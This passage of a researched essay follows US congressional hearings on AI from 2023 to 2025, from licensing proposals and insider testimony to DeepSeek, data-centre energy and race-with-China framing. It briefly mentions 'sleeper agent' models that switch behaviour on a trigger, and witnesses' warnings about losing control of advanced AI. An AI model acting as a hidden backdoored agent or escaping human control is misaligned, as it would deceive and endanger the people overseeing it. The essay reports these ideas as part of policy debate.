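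Four of the outline's five parts covered licensing, legal liability for harm, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The remaining part, which CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Murdick ran, lists as "Defend National Security and International Competition", included export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from China and Russia. The most ambitious licensing plan in Congress therefore already treated competition with China as a reason to legislate.

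### 12 September 2023: who would need a licence

Four days later the subcommittee held its third AI hearing of the year, *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith, who would testify again at the Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025, supported nearly all of the outline. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said a company should need a government licence to release one of the most advanced models, just as a person needs one to drive a car. He wanted an independent agency to issue the licences, but he thought every existing regulator would also have to learn to assess AI, since it would make no sense to take drug approvals away from the Food and Drug Administration. He also said AI that ran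 the electrical grid or the water supply should have a safety brake, which he compared to the circuit breaker in a house. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so Smith was asking for rules that would apply to his own company's products.

Ossoff had asked Altman in May which models a law should cover. This time he asked who would hold the licence: the company that trains a model, the one that sells access to it, or the one that puts it into a product. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared it to the certification Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane, and said a future "GPT-12" could go through something similar before its release. He added that developers might also have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended. Altman's proposal in May had gone further by covering development as well as release.

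Smith admitted that he could not say exactly who should need a licence. A model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, he said, but it is so expensive to build that a regulator would have only a few developers to watch. But a university researcher might publish an open-source model that did only four things well, and somebody might use it to create the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on size would miss that model, and a much lower one would cover many harmless projects. Smith called this one of the hard questions, and nobody at the hearing answered it.

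Dally told senators that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI model takes an input and produces an output, so it can't do grievous harm as long as a person stands between the output and anything dangerous. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

Dally also argued that nobody could contain the technology. Developers everywhere could read the algorithms, and the parameters of even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive. If people couldn't create models in the United States, they would create them elsewhere. He accepted licensing for high-risk uses, such as choosing a medical procedure, but wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to build and release models without huge barriers, so that the country would stay ahead.

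Dally said much the same about chips. Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology, where the United States restricts sales of a few crucial items, and Dally answered that AI had no such chokepoint. He said customers who could not buy American chips would buy them from Asia or Europe, programmers would start writing software for those chips, and the lead would move abroad. Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that American power over the chip supply chain would help the United States set rules for other countries. Nvidia had an obvious interest in Dally's view, since the export controls of October 2022 restricted what it could sell to China.

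Dally's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If anyone can carry a powerful model away on a USB drive, nobody can ensure that every user keeps a person between the model and the danger. Ossoff came close to saying this when he asked how any country could police a small, portable model built to help people make weapons of mass destruction. Hartzog said there were limits to what governments would ever know, and he worried about the surveillance they might build to find out more.

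Smith took Dally's point about chips seriously but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. He said he did not want to look back after retiring and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it anyway. He called protecting people's rights "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Hartzog added that the United States should not want to win a race to violate human rights. His main complaint was that audits, transparency and ethical principles were half measures. He told senators who went straight to guardrails that they were skipping the question of whether some systems should exist at all.

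Hawley spent most of his time on other subjects. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot from 13, asked whether it was progress for young people to lose jobs at drive-through restaurants, and told him to close Microsoft's research centres in China. He also opposed General Motors making cars there. Hawley was as hostile to China as any senator on the panel, but that did not make him less willing to regulate American companies. The doubts about legislating came from Kennedy, who said senators were not nearly ready to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose" and would probably take baby steps. He and a Democratic colleague had a short bill that would require the owner of an AI system to tell consumers who owned it and that a machine had made what they were seeing.

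### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. From 13 September to 6 December 2023, he and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums. On 12 September, Hawley thanked Smith, who was due at the first forum the next day, for being willing to answer questions in public. Blumenthal said the forums complemented his own work.

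Because the forums were private, the public record consists mostly of participants' prewritten statements and the remarks Schumer released. Outsiders cannot check who asked what, so the forums are much weaker evidence than a hearing transcript. They still show which topics the Senate's leaders considered worth their time, including "doomsday scenarios", the subject of the eighth forum.

Participants in the Senate's AI Insight Forum included a trade union official and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, 2023). Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, also attended. His written statement argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI, and that the approach of the previous fifty years would not work (Bourgon, 2023). A sceptic, Hodan Omaar of the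 Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, submitted a statement calling it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God (Omaar, 2023).

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) began by recalling the pause letter from March. He said the first hour was for long-term risks, including deadly new pathogens and systems that surpass the smartest humans, and the second for solutions. He asked the group what guardrails, "if any", the country needed, and whether other countries would follow if the United States did something to prevent or slow AGI. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) sounded more certain. He said he thought everyone could agree that Congress had to create and enforce guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from racing to the bottom. He also wanted the government to support research on alignment, the problem of making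 AI systems do what people intend, because it was key to reducing existential risk.

The ninth forum, held the same day, covered national security. The points of agreement in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) were about American leadership in AI and the robust investment in the defence AI industry that would maintain it. Within a few hours, the majority leader had endorsed both reducing existential risk and spending more to keep the US ahead in AI. Later that month he called a comprehensive, bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious" (Fortune, 2023).

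### May 2024: the roadmap

On 15 May 2024 the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page guide for the committees that would have to write any laws. Its most concrete request was for Congress to raise funding for AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators took the figure from the 2021 report of Schmidt's national security commission.

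The senators gave long-term risk much less attention. Their introduction described AI's benefits for science, medicine and the economy before its risks, and listed jobs and the application of existing laws first and doomsday scenarios last. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few explicit guardrails in the roadmap. The senators mostly recommended that committees examine how existing rules applied to AI, and supported broader laws that would cover it, such as a federal privacy act. The consultancy ML Strategies also highlighted transparency requirements, worker training and protection of sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and thought a comprehensive AI law was unlikely before the end of that Congress.

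The roadmap is good evidence that the shift toward innovation began before Republicans took over the Senate. A Democratic majority leader and three colleagues from both parties heard arguments in December 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they put innovation first in May 2024, eight months before the takeover. Heinrich, who had helped lead the solutions half of the doomsday forum, chaired a Joint Economic Committee hearing on 4 June 2024 titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. Its topics included using AI to do administrative work in health care and training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data.

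### 17 September 2024: insiders testify

Meanwhile, Blumenthal's subcommittee held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes, then returned to AGI in September 2024 with four witnesses who had worked at AI companies or helped oversee one. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

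Toner said the public's biggest misunderstanding about AI companies concerned AGI. In Hendrix's transcript, she tells senators that people in Washington tended to treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seriously trying to build it. She said many people inside those companies thought they might succeed in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. Many also believed success could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". She did not give a date of her own. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong.

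Saunders thought it plausible that somebody could build AGI in as little as three years, and he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about that time at 10 per cent or more. Part of his evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. It had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal, and he had done worse in the same competition after years of training at school. The model could also help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The 10 per cent figure was a personal judgement and he did not explain how he had reached it, though he said many colleagues at OpenAI talked in similar terms.

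Saunders could speak with more authority about what he had seen at OpenAI. For long periods, he said, he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work would fit. The team meant to find ways to control systems smarter than people no longer existed, because its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Departing staff would lose their shares in the company unless they promised not to criticise it. Saunders spoke aloud only of catastrophic harm, but *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) includes an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies mentioned loss of control and human extinction.

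Toner gave examples of internal rules that gave way under commercial pressure. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint board it had set up with OpenAI to approve launches. Hawley read out Altman's May 2023 assurance that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts. Toner replied that this description could be accurate, and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. No one from OpenAI was on the panel to respond.

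Mitchell agreed that companies left their safety staff out of important decisions, but she did not share the others' interest in AGI. She said she didn't know what it would mean for a machine to have human-level intelligence, and that developers would have more control if they built systems for specific tasks. Harris had attended conferences of computer scientists trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He had found it hard to decide whether they were right, but had noticed that they wanted nearly the same laws as he did. Licensing, liability and labels for AI-generated content would help against deepfakes and biased algorithms as well as superintelligence, so he told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter very much to Congress.

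Blumenthal agreed. He had begun the hearing by saying that AGI was "very far from science fiction", but he ended it by saying that abuses were already happening and Congress had to act on those. Of the seven senators who asked questions, most asked about other matters. Kennedy asked what good a licence would do, Klobuchar asked about journalists and election deepfakes, and Durbin asked whether the government had the expertise to regulate the industry. Blackburn asked about privacy, and then about systems that can act by themselves as well as think.

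Hawley said many witnesses over the previous year and a half had told the subcommittee that Congress should do little or nothing because the country mustn't lose the race with China. He asked Toner to explain why they were wrong. She said China was a real competitor but had become "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said the Chinese government regulated its own AI industry quite heavily, and Chinese companies were struggling with a weak economy and a shortage of chips. Americans also distrusted AI, she said, so sensible rules could make them more willing to buy it. Saunders argued that the country was more likely to lose through carelessness. If a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, he said, both countries would end up in a standoff, each afraid of what the other might do with it.

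At the hearing, Saunders and Harris both endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, but a year after announcing it the two senators had still not published a bill. Blumenthal told Durbin he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly". Klobuchar said that her narrower bills on election deepfakes had got through committee but that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding them up. In November Republicans won the Senate, which meant Blumenthal would lose his chairmanship. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law.

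### Leach's study of the six hearings

The only detailed academic study of these hearings supports Hawley's impression that witnesses had been talking about a race from early on. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined all six hearings in Blumenthal's series, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach's premise was that companies can influence the law by shaping what legislators take for granted. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read the testimony for recurring themes and found three ideas about AI that the participants shared.

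The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that future tools might help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current ones could not. Blumenthal mentioned cancer and climate at the next hearing without that qualification. Leach thinks promises on this scale make present harms, such as scams against older people, seem worth tolerating.

The second was that AI is inevitable. Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image in May. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen. Leach argues that once senators believe AI is inevitable, they stop considering whether to slow it down.

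Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Her examples include Coons's worry in May 2023 about the values built into Chinese AI, and Dally's plea to preserve the American lead. At the deepfakes hearing, the head of a small AI company warned senators not to copy China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. AI nationalism includes race framing but also covers the idea that light regulation is the American way. Leach found it among Democratic senators as well as company witnesses, starting with the first hearing.

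Her evidence shows that these arguments were present, but not whether they became more common, because she gives no counts and did not study any hearings from 2025. She appears to have done all the coding herself, with nobody checking it, and she set out to find industry influence. That may be why she does not discuss Hartzog's advice to resist the idea that AI is inevitable, or Toner's criticism of using China as an excuse.

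Some of Leach's details also need correcting. She gives the number of witnesses as 21, which matches her table, but elsewhere says industry supplied "ten of sixteen". The table gives ten industry witnesses if Marcus and Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry, are counted, but ten is less than half of 21. Her claim that the witnesses came "overwhelmingly" from industry holds only if industry includes people like Saunders, who had left a company and come to criticise it. She places Dally's remark about the American lead in the first hearing, though he testified only at the third. She also quotes Blumenthal's statement that AI is "a form of expression" as a sign that he might want to protect it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he is explaining why the First Amendment makes it hard to ban deceptive election ads, and shortly afterwards he says foreign governments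 have no right to that protection.

Leach's broadest claim is that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the power of its developers. This is also her hardest claim to accept, because both men had proposed that the government should be able to refuse a company permission to release its most important product. Her quotations still show that the race with China was part of the debate even in the hearings remembered for licensing and extinction.

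### November 2024: a Manhattan Project for AGI

At the September hearing Durbin had contrasted AI with the Manhattan Project, which the government inspired, funded, staffed and built. Two months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commissioners defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". They also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority.

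The commissioners agreed with Toner and Saunders that AGI was a serious prospect and that the government had to act on it, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the United States had to get AGI before China. Risk witnesses had told Congress that nobody yet knew how to control AGI. A government programme might have dealt with Saunders's complaint about poor security at OpenAI, but it would not by itself have dealt with his other complaint, that no one knew how to make such a system safe.

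The recommendation also assumed that China was in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes this, citing the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The paper also warns that China might feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Chinese intentions are hard to establish from outside, which is a reason not to make a crash programme the first of 32 priorities.

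Congress did not have to follow the commission's advice, and the commission's members were still promoting it in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of them. Axios described a broad, bipartisan desire in Washington to outcompete China and reported that neither Congress nor the new Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much.

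## January to April 2025: a new majority, DeepSeek and hearings on energy

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and that day revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Matheny had suggested that threshold to the House Science Committee in June 2023. Congress had passed no law that could replace the order.

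Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion of private money into American data centres, at the White House with Altman and the leaders of Oracle and SoftBank. The administration also promised quicker permits, according to the law firm Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers*. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order. "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" gave officials 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

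On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as many investors feared after R1's release that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips than expected. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks.

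### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December, and offered R1 in a free chatbot app that showed users the steps. The app soon topped the download rankings. DeepSeek also published the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run the models. It withheld its training code and complete training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*.

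Much of the alarm was about how little DeepSeek appeared to have spent. It reported that training V3 had taken 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Commentators compared this figure, which was for V3 and not R1, with the hundreds of millions that American companies were spending. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that the comparison was unfair. In his testimony, *DeepSeek* (2025), he said the figure covered only the final, successful run. It excluded hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model for users, he said, though DeepSeek's own breakdown does include a very small amount for fine-tuning. The figure also excluded the price of the hardware. Allen cited an estimate that DeepSeek and its parent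 company, an investment firm, had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

Allen judged DeepSeek's January models to be about as good as the best American ones from the summer of 2024. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research group, put the gap at about eight months. He also thought the low cost of DeepSeek's V3 was less remarkable than it looked. V3 had cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of about four each year. That trend would make a model only about two and a half times cheaper after eight months, so Fist's numbers still leave DeepSeek with a real gain in efficiency.

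### House Science takes DeepSeek as a warning

Allen and Fist testified on 8 April before the House Science Committee's research subcommittee, at a hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". The other witnesses were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University.

Members of both parties treated R1 as a warning. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in her opening statement, *DeepSeek* (2025), that people were calling it a "sputnik moment". Lofgren said in her own statement (2025) that many Americans had realized how insecure their country's lead was. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, was worried about what the Chinese model might mean for Americans' privacy and security.

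The witnesses disagreed on how bad the news was. Thierer titled the first part of *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) "China Has Caught Up", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of eight months. Fist called the comparison with Sputnik misleading because the satellite was a leap in capability built with Soviet technology, whereas DeepSeek had relied on American chips and research. He was more concerned that American companies would adopt free Chinese models with flaws that nobody could detect.

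They also asked for different things. Thierer made eight requests, including open-source development, more competitive energy markets and a federal law that would override or suspend state AI laws. Republicans on the subcommittee suggested preempting state laws could help the country compete with DeepSeek, according to MLex's *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek*. Allen wanted more money and skilled staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Fist wanted a government team that could assess foreign models before they made headlines.

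Stoyanovich told members it was not "to anybody's benefit to be engaging in the Cold War on this", because people find ways to do things differently and more cheaply, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. But Thierer wrote in his account for the R Street Institute that winning the "AI Cold War" had clearly become a top concern in Congress.

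### What DeepSeek did to the argument about chips

Allen blamed part of DeepSeek's success on a gap in the export controls of October 2022, which restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded by slowing the data connections on its best chips without reducing their processing power, so it could legally sell them in China. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on one of these chips, the H800. The Biden administration closed the gap a year after imposing the controls, and Nvidia's sales to China in the meantime exceeded $9 billion. When Dally told senators in September 2023 that AI had no chokepoint, his company could still sell the H800 to Chinese customers.

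Opponents of export controls could point to R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Allen thought this argument had some merit, but he rejected the claim that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of the best chips. Fist quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money. Allen thought the greater danger was that China would learn to make enough good chips of its own. He expected the Chinese technology company Huawei to expand its production of AI chips dramatically.

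Eight days later, the House China committee issued a report calling DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and demanded information from Nvidia about its sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Panel Calls DeepSeek a Risk, Presses Nvidia Over Sales* (2025). The committee recommended broader controls, more money for enforcement and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, according to Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025). It also wanted national security agencies to prepare for destabilising surprises from advanced AI.

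### How electricity became AI policy

Lawmakers mostly took DeepSeek as a sign that China was close, and argued that the United States therefore needed more of everything, including power stations. DeepSeek's models ran on less powerful chips and used less energy, which seemed to weaken the case for building more stations, but Mintz saw no sign that this had reduced the appetite for new power.

Electricity became part of AI policy because companies train and run their models on chips in data centres, and a large data centre can use as much power as a city. That power has to come from new plants over new transmission lines, and both need permits. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, told House members that getting transmission in place took 18 years on average. Anyone who believed that the side with the most computing power would win the race therefore had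 a reason to care about permits.

House Republicans had linked AI to energy before DeepSeek or Trump's return. On 4 June 2024 the energy subcommittee of House Energy and Commerce held a hearing called "Powering AI: Examining America's Energy and Technology Future". Gabby Miller published the transcript for Tech Policy Press. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, recalled a 2023 hearing on AI and energy. So a new majority does not explain why the subject came up, at least in the House, though members spent far more time on it in 2025.

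The same subcommittee returned to the subject on 5 March 2025 with "Scaling for Growth: Meeting the Demand for Reliable, Affordable Electricity". The witnesses were three power industry executives, Todd Brickhouse, Asim Haque and Noel Black, and a Duke University researcher, Tyler Norris. All four wanted faster permits and quicker connections to the grid. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, said the country was in "an arms race for artificial intelligence" and lacked the capacity to win it.

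Norris proposed a cheaper alternative to a building programme. Grids are built for the few hours of the year when demand peaks. If new data centres could cut their consumption during some of those hours, by using their own generators or moving work elsewhere, the existing system could supply four or five projects the size of Stargate. The cuts he proposed would total 0.5 per cent of a data centre's maximum running time, or roughly 44 hours a year. He also said DeepSeek had made it uncertain how much energy AI would need, but neither point did much to change the tone of the debate.

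On 1 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled "America's AI Moonshot: The Economics of AI, Data Centers ...". Its chair, Eric Burlison of Missouri, pushed for faster permitting, while Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat, raised civil liberties, copyright and the environment, according to Freshfields. Members of both parties favoured different fuels, but few seemed to doubt that the country needed more power.

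### 9 April: "Converting Energy into Intelligence"

The largest of these hearings came about because Brett Guthrie, the new chair of House Energy and Commerce, heard Schmidt present *Genesis*, the book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, at the Library of Congress and wanted all his committee's members to hear it. In the official transcript, the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), Guthrie sums up Schmidt's message as the United States versus China, "and who will win the war for AI". He told Schmidt that it had given him a sense of mission for his time as chairman.

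The four witnesses wanted the following:

- Schmidt asked for energy of every kind, more immigration by highly skilled people and "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats".
- Manish Bhatia of Micron, which makes memory chips, asked for faster permits and a longer, larger tax credit for chip factories. He said building and running one in the United States cost 35 to 45 per cent more than in Asia.
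- David Turk, Biden's deputy energy secretary, asked Congress to keep the tax credits for clean energy and require government testing of new models.
- Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, wanted a national reserve of government data and a single federal standard in place of state laws.

The forecasts at the March and April hearings pointed in the same direction but measured different things.

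| Witness | What the forecast measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Norris (5 March) | Data centres' share of growth in US electricity demand through 2028 | Up to 44% |
| Schmidt (9 April) | Extra power for data centres | 29 gigawatts by 2027, then 67 more by 2030 |
| Turk (9 April), citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Data centres' share of all US electricity | 4.4% in 2023, 6.7% to 12% by 2028 |
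| Bhatia (9 April), citing one estimate | Growth in US demand from all sources over five years | 128 gigawatts, or more than 15% |

Schmidt said that an average American nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt, and that companies were planning single data centres that would need ten. He also said many people expected the industry's share of electricity generation to go from 3 per cent to 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure can't be right, because his own forecast adds up to 96 gigawatts. That is less than the growth Bhatia expected from all sources, which was only a little over 15 per cent of national demand.

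Democrats on the committee accepted that the United States was in a race with China and accused Trump of losing it. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, their senior member, said tariffs were raising the price of steel, aluminium and chips. Turk said he could not think of a worse policy for anyone who wanted to power AI quickly. He added that renewables and storage would make up 93 per cent of the capacity added to the grid in 2025, so repealing their tax credits would slow the growth in supply. When DeGette asked Bhatia whether Micron had just announced surcharges because of the tariffs, he said only that the situation was evolving.

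### Superintelligence as something China might get first

Schmidt's opening statement contained a forecast as alarming as any senators had heard in 2023. He said that some people expected human-level AI within three or four years, that the industry believed superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and that nobody in the room, including him, was prepared for it. But the danger he described was that China would reach superintelligence first and change the balance of power in ways Americans could not predict or deal with. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He did not discuss whether Americans could control their own superintelligence, which had been the subject of Russell's testimony in July 2023.

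A month earlier, Schmidt and Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. The paper treated loss of control as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. The hearing was about energy and competitiveness, and Schmidt presented the part of his argument relevant to those subjects.

Members then used it to support their own priorities. Schmidt asked Palmer whether he would act now if he knew for certain that in five years China could launch cyberattacks the United States had no defence against. "Absolutely," Palmer replied, and concluded that the country had to start mining and refining rare earth elements immediately. Schmidt agreed, and within a few minutes they were discussing small nuclear reactors. Hawley had used Amodei's testimony in a similar way in July 2023.

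Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked Schmidt what light-touch regulation would involve. Schmidt wanted officials to study China's systems in secret, and thought an agreement that kept the government aware of what American companies were doing was "probably a good thing". He said the companies were trying very hard to keep their models safe. He later predicted that Congress would eventually regulate them fairly heavily because their work was so important, but said he was not calling for it.

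Turk came closest to the proposals of 2023. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, asked him what the risks were and who should address them. He answered that AI companies do not employ nuclear weapons experts, nor should they, so government specialists needed to check that a model could not help terrorists build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The checks had to happen before release, he said, because a published model is very hard to withdraw. Companies were already cooperating voluntarily, and Turk wanted to make it compulsory. Amodei had requested something similar in July 2023, but Turk presented it as compatible with winning the race, which he said the country must not lose.

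Warnings about catastrophe continued elsewhere that spring, usually tied to national security. At a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI and cyber operations on 25 March, witnesses said the pursuit of AGI could cause international tension like that of the nuclear arms race, according to K&L Gates' *AI Updates* (2025). Fist's testimony on DeepSeek included Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a certain date or situation triggers different behaviour. He asked for a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project to work out how AI models reach their decisions. Russell had wanted this knowledge for control, but Fist argued that it would make American models more reliable, expose Chinese backdoors and justify defence funding.

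### 2 April: "What has changed?"

Of these hearings, the House Judiciary hearing of 2 April focused least on catastrophic risk and most on regulation. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition". The House Judiciary Committee's transcript (2025) opens with his complaint that some people wanted sweeping rules, "or even whole new agencies", in the name of safety and fairness. Graham, also a Republican, had wanted a new agency two years earlier.

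Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed with Fitzgerald. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, said state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills since January and asked Congress for a single national approach. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, also suggested preempting state laws, and wanted regulators to be humbler about antitrust. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought existing antitrust law was adequate. The fourth, Alvaro Bedoya, was a Democrat whom Trump had recently removed from the Federal Trade Commission, and he was fighting the removal in court. He asked for a workplace privacy law because employers were recording call-centre staff and others to train software that might replace them.

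Chilson welcomed what he called a shift in the federal conversation from fear to opportunity, and credited the Trump administration with it. The Democrats talked about rents, privacy, Bedoya's dismissal and Elon Musk's access to government data, not extinction. Lou Correa of California, the only one of them to discuss China at length, thought the American lead had shrunk from a couple of years to perhaps two months or even a couple of weeks. That was a much shorter lead than Allen and Fist would estimate the following week. Jerrold Nadler of New York put into the record an article arguing that Chinese AI was growing rapidly under stronger antitrust enforcement than America's.

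Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, recalled that AI executives had spent two years asking Washington to regulate them, and quoted Altman's testimony of May 2023 that the technology could go "quite wrong". Now, he said, three lobbyists had come to ask for no regulation at all. He asked, "What has changed, Ms. Melugin?" She replied that she was not a lobbyist. Johnson said her funding came from the industry, then moved on to Musk, and nobody returned to the question. Altman testified before a Senate committee again five weeks later.

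## The Senate Commerce hearing of 8 May 2025

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed licensing there. He appeared before the Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The other three witnesses were also executives. In the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz introduces their companies as critical parts of the AI supply chain.

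| Witness | Company and its place in the supply chain | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, which develops models and runs ChatGPT | Faster building of data centres, power plants and chip factories; certainty about training data; light federal rules |
| Lisa Su | AMD, which designs chips | More domestic chipmaking, open technical standards, skilled immigration, simple export rules |
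| Michael Intrator | CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI | Faster permits, consistent rules across the country, narrowly aimed export controls |
| Brad Smith | Microsoft, which builds data centres and sells AI applications | More electricians, AI training for workers, federal research money, exports without caps |

The companies were also one another's customers and suppliers. CoreWeave had a nearly $12 billion contract to provide OpenAI with computing power, and AMD worked with both OpenAI and Microsoft. Smith brought a chart of the "AI tech stack", with infrastructure at the bottom, models in the middle and applications on top, and told senators that "we are all in this together". The panel included no academics or representatives of advocacy groups, so any challenge to the industry had to come from the senators.

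### Cruz's argument

Cruz began with China. He said whichever country led in AI would shape the global order of the 21st century, and that America had to win for the sake of its economy and security. He then said the United States could either keep to its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt the "command and control policies of Europe".

Cruz's model was the internet of the 1990s. Congress deregulated communications in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, President Clinton negotiated agreements that protected American technology exports, and in 1998 Congress passed a moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not hold back online commerce. Cruz said that by 2000 the country had seen five straight years of historic gains in productivity and investment. He added that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than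 50 per cent larger. He attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas.

This account oversimplifies the history. The size of the gap depends partly on exchange rates, and shale has little to do with how governments regulate software. Cruz also said the tax moratorium was for ten years, but Congress originally passed it for three and later extended it. The error is relevant because he ended the hearing by asking about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules, an idea that Republicans soon turned into the AI moratorium.

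Cruz's view was also the opposite of the one Blumenthal and many other senators had taken in 2023, that the light regulation of social media was a mistake. The Telecommunications Act that Cruz praised contained Section 230, the protection from lawsuits that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to deny to AI companies.

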